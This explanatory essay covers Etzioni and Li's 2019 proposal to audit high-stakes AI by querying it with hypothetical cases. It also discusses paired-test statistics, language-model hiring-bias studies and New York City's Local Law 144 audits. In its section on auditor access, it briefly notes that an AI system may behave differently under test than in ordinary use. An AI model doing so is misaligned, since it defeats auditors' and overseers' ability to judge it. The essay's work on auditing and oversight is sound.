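# Etzioni and Li's 2019 proposal for automated auditing of high-stakes AI decisions

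## What did Etzioni and Li propose, and how was it received?

Oren Etzioni and Michael Li gave the name "auditable AI" to AI systems that outsiders can test by sending them hypothetical cases and comparing their decisions. They had in mind systems whose decisions seriously affect people, in fields such as lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice. Wired published their article, *High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited*, on 18 July 2019, according to Etzioni's page at the University of Washington.

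Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which he led from 2013 until late 2022. He had researched web search, online price comparison and software that extracts facts from text. Li had worked at Google, JPMorgan and other companies before founding The Data Incubator, which trains data scientists and places them with employers, according to O'Reilly's conference profile *Michael Li* (2019). A training company bought the firm five months before the article appeared, as Pragmatic Institute's *Pragmatic Marketing Joins with The Data Incubator* (2019) announced.

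### The worries of the time

The most common example in these debates was COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Berscheid and Roewer-Despres (2019) report in *Beyond Transparency* that a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found COMPAS only about 20% accurate at identifying violent reoffenders, and about twice as likely to give an unfavourable result for black defendants as for white ones. They also describe a Wisconsin judge who overturned a plea deal after seeing a defendant's score, although the developer had designed the program to guide treatment. They cite a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans opposed the automated decision systems then in use, chiefly because they feared bias and doubted that the decisions were sound.

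Amazon scrapped an AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women. *Towards algorithm auditing* cites this case, among others, to argue that business and government will need an industry of algorithm auditors.

People outside the companies had little chance to find such faults, because most of these systems were black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term both for formulas too complicated for any human to follow, such as deep neural networks, and for formulas that their owners keep secret, such as COMPAS. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the COMPAS model if the company published it.

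### What the two authors proposed

Etzioni and Li proposed that AI systems be "queried externally with hypothetical cases". An auditor submits a real or invented case, records the decision, then changes a detail and resubmits the case to see whether the decision changes. Software submits the cases, so the process can be fast, automatic and very detailed. Etzioni and Li preferred this to explainable AI, the usual approach to black-box systems in 2019. In the most common form of explainable AI, a developer builds a simpler model that imitates the original and presents the simpler model's reasoning as the reason for a decision.

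Etzioni and Li gave two example questions for an audit: what happens if the defendant's gender changes, and what happens if the loan applicants live in a historically minority neighbourhood? The first calls for a paired test, in which two cases differ in only one trait. The second concerns a subtler problem, since an address can carry information about race even when the system isn't given an applicant's race. They also wanted audits to catch brittleness, where a system works well on ordinary cases but fails on slightly unusual ones.

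The method requires only black-box access, meaning that the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but doesn't need to see the code or the training data. A vendor that guards its formula as a trade secret could still allow the queries. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a more intrusive arrangement that would let auditors see more. Outside auditors would get secure access to a developer's private information and check whether its claims about safety, privacy or fairness are true.

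Etzioni and Li's main reason for preferring audits was independence. The maker of a system controls the explanations that come with it, and they thought a neutral third party would be a far better check on bias. Auditors sort their work into three types, which Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) apply to AI in *Who Audits the Auditors?* In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. In a second-party audit, it pays a contractor to do so. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and works for neither its maker nor its users. The researcher Deb Raji, in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, counts civil society groups, law firms, investigative journalists and academics among third-party auditors.

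There were also technical reasons to distrust explanations. Rudin points out that a model built to explain another by imitating it can never match the original everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. Even an imitation that predicts well may use different factors from the original. Suppose a model forecasts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its forecasts from race, which would suggest that a defendant scored badly for being black even though the original never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS.

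Auditors can also use queries to test an explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, an auditor can submit the same application with $1,000 less debt and see whether the answer changes. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself* observes that without auditing requirements, applicants will struggle to know whether the explanations they receive are accurate or hide bias.

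### Where the idea came from

Social scientists had audited human decisions in much the same way for decades. Head and Metaxa, in *AI Auditing*, trace the practice to activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of different races equally. Later, teams of testers applied in person for the same flats and jobs and compared results. Researchers then began sending applications by post, which made large samples affordable. In the most famous of these studies, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, varying the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back.

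From about 2010, researchers applied the method to software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when someone searched for a black-sounding name. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on a varied set of faces and found that they performed worst on darker-skinned women. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents this study as an example of good auditing. Both studies came before the Wired article, and neither required access to the software's inner workings.

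Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had written a popular book on harmful algorithms, had already founded an auditing firm in 2016 (O'Neil 2023, *Dealing with High Impact AI*). The firm offered a seal of approval for algorithms it judged accurate, unbiased and fair, which Wired compared to the labels on organic fruit (*This logo is like an "organic" sticker for algorithms*). The word "auditability" was also in use. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* quotes a principle very close to Etzioni and Li's proposal, from FAT-ML, a group of researchers working on fairness and accountability in machine learning. Under this principle, developers should let interested third parties probe an algorithm through suitable technical interfaces and permissive terms of use.

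Etzioni had proposed a related idea in 2016, when he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, published *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* in *Communications of the ACM*. They called for "AI guardians", AI programs that oversee other AI programs. They argued that humans could not do this alone because AI systems are opaque, make more and more choices without a person involved, and keep learning after their release, so they may drift from their programmers' guidelines.

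The Etzionis described several kinds of guardian. An interrogator would find out why a fleet of drones kept crashing. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure the car did not learn to speed from the drivers around it. Hospitals would use an auditor to examine the treatment advice that software gives for intensive care patients. They argued that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it watches, just as a circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring it protects. They also argued that humans should have final authority over both the guardian and the system.

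Auditable AI is a smaller and more practical idea than AI guardians. It keeps the interrogation but drops the permanent overseer and the attempt to encode values. Issues in Science and Technology's *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) brought up the guardians again when more than 1,000 technologists and scholars asked for a six-month halt to advanced AI development.

In the same year as the Wired article, Berscheid and Roewer-Despres proposed requiring documentation for systems used in high-impact fields. They distinguish the developer of a system, the client who deploys it (such as a court or hospital) and the subject it makes decisions about. Before the system could be used, the developer would file a document stating its purpose, its training data, its known limits and how the developer had checked it for bias. The client would file another, stating where it would use the system,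 how it would tell people about that use and how they could appeal. Experts would review both documents. Berscheid and Roewer-Despres argue that under these rules, a court that wanted to use COMPAS for sentencing would have been refused, because the developer had never validated it for that purpose.

Hypothetical queries would not have caught that misuse, because a program can treat every pair of defendants alike and still be unsuited to the task. Queries also give defendants no way to appeal. But the filing system relies heavily on developers' reports of their own tests, and a developer who looks for bias in the wrong place will report none. An outside audit could check those reports, so the two proposals would work better together than alone.

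### The case for models that people can read

Rudin, in a paper finalized in 2019, made the more drastic proposal that courts, hospitals and lenders stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models simple enough for a person to follow. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, she disputes the common assumption that this would reduce accuracy, because simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well on such data.

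Her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. She compares COMPAS with a model made of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

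Nobody has to query a model like that, because its rules can be read. The first rule shows that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A readable model can still treat men and women differently, but a judge or a defence lawyer can see the difference and argue about it.

Rudin proposed a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. She conceded that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies can hardly make money from a model made of three rules that anyone may copy.

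Etzioni and Li differ most from Rudin on trade secrets. Auditing a system through outside queries lets a company keep its formula secret, whereas Rudin regards that secrecy as a large part of the problem. Her argument is hard to rebut for risk scores built on a few columns of structured data. It is weaker for systems that work on images or free text, because readable models are much harder to build for those tasks. Outside testing remains useful for such systems even if one objects to secrecy.

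### The response

The article drew little direct response. Title searches turn up no scholarly work that cites it, although such searches can miss citations. The only substantial reply found is a 2021 blog post by Tobi Olabode, *Can Auditable AI Improve Fairness in Models?*, subtitled "Not unique but very useful".

"Not unique" referred to Google's What-If Tool, free software for probing machine-learning models, which Wexler (2018) had introduced in *The What-If Tool* ten months before the Wired article. A user picks one person from a dataset, edits a value such as age or income, and runs the model again to see whether its prediction changes. The tool can also find the most similar person who got the opposite result, and compare how a model performs for different groups. It treats the model as a black box. So Olabode was right that software for asking hypothetical questions already existed,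 and that a developer could use it without waiting for an auditor.

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) report in *The What-If Tool* that the tool's designers had hoped to serve data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users need a trained model and a dataset, and after trials with various users the team settled on people with some experience of machine learning. The tool can work on a third party's system if someone connects it to one, but a journalist who wanted to question COMPAS would not have had access to it. The tool was also an interactive display for exploring by hand, while Etzioni and Li wanted automated questioning, but access was the bigger obstacle for outsiders.

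Olabode granted that an outside auditor is useful because it can publish its findings and has no reason to hide data that make the system look bad. But he doubted that companies would agree to be audited. A firm that does may learn that its product is seriously flawed, and then lose its customers. It may also welcome the audit as good publicity, receive a damning report and carry on as before, especially if fixing the flaws would cut its revenue.

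His other objection was that auditors need to know the field to choose which traits to vary. For loan applications they vary race or gender, but for a system that decides who should get a medicine, the traits that matter may be symptoms or earlier illnesses, and the audit team will probably need a doctor. Tests written for one field will not work in the next, which limits how far the work can be automated. Olabode suggested common standards, a standard interface through which systems would report their results to auditors, and repeat audits after release, because new data may change how a system behaves.

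The evidence since then mostly supports him on companies' willingness to be audited. Raji told Stanford HAI that many firms have become good at avoiding outside auditors, who have no legal protection for their work. Twitter was an exception, but only after public complaints that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, the company then made code and data available, and both its own team and independent researchers confirmed the bias.

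Olabode thought an industry regulator might have to set the rules, though he doubted governments yet knew enough to write them. Others have since argued more confidently for requiring audits. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, fault existing policy for neglecting what other fields have learned about involving third parties, and Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call for government-mandated audits by professional auditors. By then, New York City had tried mandating audits of automated hiring tools through Local Law 144 of 2021.

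## What does changing the inputs reveal, and what does it miss?

Auditors have two main ways to look for bias in a system's decisions. They can change an input and see whether the decision changes, as Etzioni and Li proposed. Or they can leave the inputs alone and compare how often the system approves people from different groups. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### The paired test

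In a paired test, an auditor might take 1,000 job applications from men and submit each one twice, the second time with a woman's name, recording 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. Subtracting the woman's result from the man's gives 1, 0 or −1 for each pair, and the average over all pairs estimates the effect of gender. An average of 0.02 means that men get a yes two percentage points more often than otherwise identical women.

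The auditor must then check whether chance could have produced the difference. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer tell her nothing about its direction. Suppose that only the man gets a yes in b pairs, and only the woman does in c pairs. If the name makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, measures how far apart they are:

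χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty. Shuffling the labels is another way to estimate the role of chance. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), researchers randomly shuffled name labels 1,000 times within matched groups of AI-written résumé summaries to see what differences would arise if names did not matter. The real differences in sentence length were statistically significant by this test but amounted to less than one word, so statistical significance does not show that a difference is large enough to matter.

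Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, complicate this test because they may answer the same question differently each time. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of reruns of unchanged cases. If changing a name changes 8% of such a system's decisions, that alone is not evidence of bias. The auditor also has to rerun the unchanged cases and check whether the changes that follow a new name tend to go in one direction.

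Comparing many groups at once can also make noise look like bias. If the system treats six groups alike and the noise follows a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will still be, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two repeat runs. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AgentFairBench*. In an earlier draft, they had mistaken a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias.

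### Comparing outcomes

The other method starts from the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the system approves:

selection rate = approved applicants / all applicants in the group

The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule takes no account of the number of applicants, so auditors often add a two-sample z-test:

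z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the selection rates for groups A and B, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty.

An invented lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the impact ratio, which measures the size of the gap, is 0.70. The z statistic, which measures the strength of the evidence for a gap, is about 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the lender had approved 30 of 50 applicants from A and 21 of 50 from B, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only 1.8, so the evidence would be weaker.

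Comparing outcomes requires knowing each applicant's group, which is often unrecorded. US law prohibits lenders from collecting protected traits such as race from applicants for loans other than mortgages, so *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, estimated them. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the trait.

### One lender under both tests

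Suppose the lender's model receives each applicant's income, debts and postcode, but not their group. The auditor relabels every B applicant as an A applicant and resubmits the files. The model's inputs haven't changed, so it makes the same 1,000 decisions, and the paired test finds no bias.

She then gives each B applicant a postcode from a neighbourhood where mostly A people live, without changing their income or debts. The model now approves 570 of them, 150 more than before. The impact ratio rises to 0.95 and z falls to about 1.4. The postcode was a proxy, an input that carries information about a trait the system is not given, and it accounted for 150 of the gap of 180 approvals. The other 30 may come from other inputs or from chance.

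A paired test therefore detects bias only through the inputs the auditor varies. If she had varied only the group label, she would have cleared the lender. The outcome comparison showed the gap immediately but not its cause, since lower incomes or larger debts in group B could have produced the same figures.

Tracing the gap to the postcode does not settle whether the lender may use postcodes. The lender might answer that more borrowers default in those areas, and only repayment data could test that claim. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* used such data to compare what the company earned on loans to different groups. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers got better interest rates than other groups, and women got worse rates than men. A model that used race and gender could have narrowed the gaps, but US law forbids lenders to do that. The audit covered only the price of loans, so a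 lender that refused minority applicants at random and then priced the remaining loans fairly would have passed.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers have recently run many paired tests on language models, often with job applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. They invented four pairs of applicants for each advertisement, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. They tested thirteen of the models for gender bias in the same way, with 48,048 pairs each.

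The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443 (χ² of about 186). Gao and colleagues copied their method from an earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies, which had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing so many models.

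The table gives the results for six of the fourteen. A plus sign means that the model favoured White or male applicants.

| Model | Released | Share called back (race test) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
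| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training caused it. They did not test that explanation, and only one of the models they studied is from the older generation.

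Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule easily. GPT-3.5-turbo called back roughly 92% of White-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, and it called back so few people that a gap of 5.8 points gave men a ratio of roughly 0.8. An average gap near zero can also hide many individual differences. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 12% of pairs, but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Only repeat runs could show how many of them came from the names.

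The surrounding text can matter more than the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple set-up, the gaps between groups were about two points or less. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and wherever the added detail produced bias, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity language from one company's description made little difference.

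Karvonen and Marks also read the models' stated reasons. For one model, they examined 63 résumés on which the decision had changed with the applicant's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. This supports Etzioni and Li's preference for outside queries over a system's own explanations.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. Their prompts were short and gave no details about a company, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with prompts of that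 kind. To learn how an employer's system treats applicants, an auditor should therefore test it with the employer's own instructions and background text.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran a similar experiment with loan files. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, location and loan terms, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White-named application and 10 the Black-named one, a gap well within what chance would produce.

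Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the 48 successive layers in which Gemma processes a text. The internal difference between the two versions of an application grew until near the last layer. When they amplified that difference in the middle layers, almost all of the 32 White-named approvals in a smaller sample became refusals. This shows that the model kept information about race that could affect its decisions, which swapping names had not revealed. It does not show that the model treats applicants unequally, because nobody amplifies the difference this way in ordinary use.

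### Does changing a name isolate race?

Names can signal class and national origin as well as race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also read the Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never did so for the White names, and they took people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. A name test therefore measures the response to race, class and origin together. It remains useful for detecting unfair treatment, such as rejecting an applicant because her name suggests poverty, but it is weaker evidence that race itself was the cause.

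Details other than the name can also reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a nearby, mostly White university, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race, which suggests that race contributed to it, though college prestige or region could also have played a part. An employer who deletes names before screening may therefore leave the bias in place.

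The size and direction of the measured bias can depend on which sign of a group the audit uses, as Tonneau and colleagues found in a test with 14.8 million prompts. Young and Matthews, who cite this test, recommend using several names for each group so that one unusual name doesn't determine the result. A version with no name is also useful because it can reveal a penalty that swapping one name for another could miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name.

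### Do invented cases resemble real applicants?

Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to judge their invented cases. The loan files scored 4.33 out of 5 for realism but only 2.92 for having enough information. The underwriter said nobody could decide one small-business application without knowing the firm's cash flow and existing debts. A system may give a name either more or less weight when the file contains so little other information.

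A paired test can tolerate some of this because it compares each case with itself under a different name, so the cases need not mirror the real population to show that a name matters. But the size of the effect depends on the mix of cases. A different name doesn't change the decision for strong or weak applicants, so most changes occur in borderline cases, which Morla and colleagues deliberately made the largest group in their test. A regulator can't use an average from such a set to work out how many real applicants lose a job or a loan because of their name.

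### How much access does an auditor need?

Everything described so far, apart from the work inside the models, requires only black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this access is not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny share of a system's possible inputs, and their choice of inputs affects what they find. They also cannot examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that screens its answers. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. A system may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

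Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal calculations, as Tripathy and Buckmann could with an open model, and to have the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. In the lending example, a list of the model's inputs would have pointed the auditor to the postcode before she sent any queries.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access to the finished model. Access to the training data, the training method or the model's general design is not enough, because developers can use the same data or design to build models that behave quite differently. Only access to the finished model gives direct evidence about the system that people will face, and black-box access is the most limited form of such access. Black-box access also protects trade secrets and private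 data, and it lets auditors apply the same test to different systems and repeat it after an update.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions and are not always enough. But they see no clear need for more access in an audit that compares selection rates, provided the auditor has a suitable set of applicants. They worry that broad access would expose valuable secrets, whereas Casper and colleagues think developers can manage that risk. Auditors could run their analyses through a remote connection that prevents them from copying the model, or work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Cen and Alur have the better case for measuring a gap in approvals. But an auditor who has to find the cause of a gap, or give assurance about untested cases, needs more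 than queries.

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which forces the auditor to state in advance what would count as a failure. For selection rates, the requirement could be:

|p_A − p_B| − η ≤ 0

Here η is the largest gap that the rules allow, say 0.05. The auditor must choose what to presume. If she presumes that the lender complies, she needs strong evidence to fail it. The invented lender would fail on its 2,000 records but pass if it handed over only 100 with the same selection rates, so it has a reason to disclose as little as possible. If she presumes that the lender violates the rules, it must prove that its gap is small enough, which gives it a reason to supply more data. But a small lender with only 50 applicants in each group could not prove this even if it approved both groups at the same rate.

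## Have laws required such audits, and have they worked?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial decision software. *Local Law 144*, which the City Council passed in November 2021, forbids employers to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection twice delayed enforcing the law while it wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

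### What the law requires

The law covers software that gives each candidate a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

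For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

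The employer must then publish a summary on its website with the rates and ratios, the source of the data, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using a tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use one and which qualifications the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the department's rule does not require employers to provide one.

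The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's penalty schedule starts at $375, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022).

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, confirms that the law lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the audit finds. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Supporters of Local Law 144 expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to look for fairer tools.

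### How it differs from the 2019 proposal

An auditor under Local Law 144 normally counts what happened to past applicants, whereas Etzioni and Li proposed querying the system with hypothetical cases. Auditors may use invented "test data" only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standard for the test data. Auditors may add paired tests to the required calculations, but they don't have to. The typical audit therefore only compares outcomes, which can show a gap but not its cause.

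The auditor is also only partly independent. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not hold a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so Costanza-Chock and colleagues would class this as a second-party audit. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers lease their tools. The law puts the duty on the employer alone, although the vendor holds the training data and knows how the system works. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that several employers may pool their records for one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of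 job, and that this can hide bias in particular roles.

Some of the auditing work is now automated, as Etzioni and Li hoped. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the tests the law requires. They ran into problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the choice of measures, which faster software does not solve.

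### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job separately. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

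In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because a full audit contains up to 23 ratios, some for tiny groups. In the example in the department's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Still, chance in small groups is unlikely to explain all the low ratios. They all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's.

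Missing data make the figures harder to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

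s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all.

The department's example shows how wide the range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 people is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate could be from 170/640 to 420/640, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. An apparently acceptable audit result is therefore compatible with a large disadvantage for Black applicants or with none.

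Among the published audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all those applicants came from one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Auditors can't narrow the range by estimating race from names or addresses, because the department forbids it. Paired tests would not have this problem.

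The scoring rate can also miss gaps among the top scorers, which matter because few employers interview everyone above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the published audit would not show. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps at every point in the range of scores.

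Some audits had little connection with any real tool. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so an audit based on them would tend to clear any tool. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

An impact ratio under the law can't exceed 1, because it compares each group with the most successful one, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from disagreements over which groups could serve as the standard of comparison. Employers also left out required facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer had started using the tool. Some companies still drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening. One auditor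 declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### Employers that publish nothing

Probably only a small minority of the employers that use such tools have published an audit, but nobody knows how small. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

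The others were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. Many could have decided that the law did not apply to them, since it leaves that judgement to the employer. An employer that gives a tool's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives the score and the interview equal weight does not. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is violating the law or is exempt from it.

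The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law did change that company's hiring practice, though the researchers couldn't establish whether applicants were better off.

Employers have good reasons not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in one. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report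 with low ratios for two groups before the study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. One would expect this pattern if employers mainly publish good results, although the study can't prove that they do. Either way, the published audits are a poor guide to the tools that New York employers use.

### Enforcement

The department relied almost entirely on complaints to find violations, and received very few. Applicants who see no notice can't easily tell that a tool was used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and judged the enforcement "ineffective".

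The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

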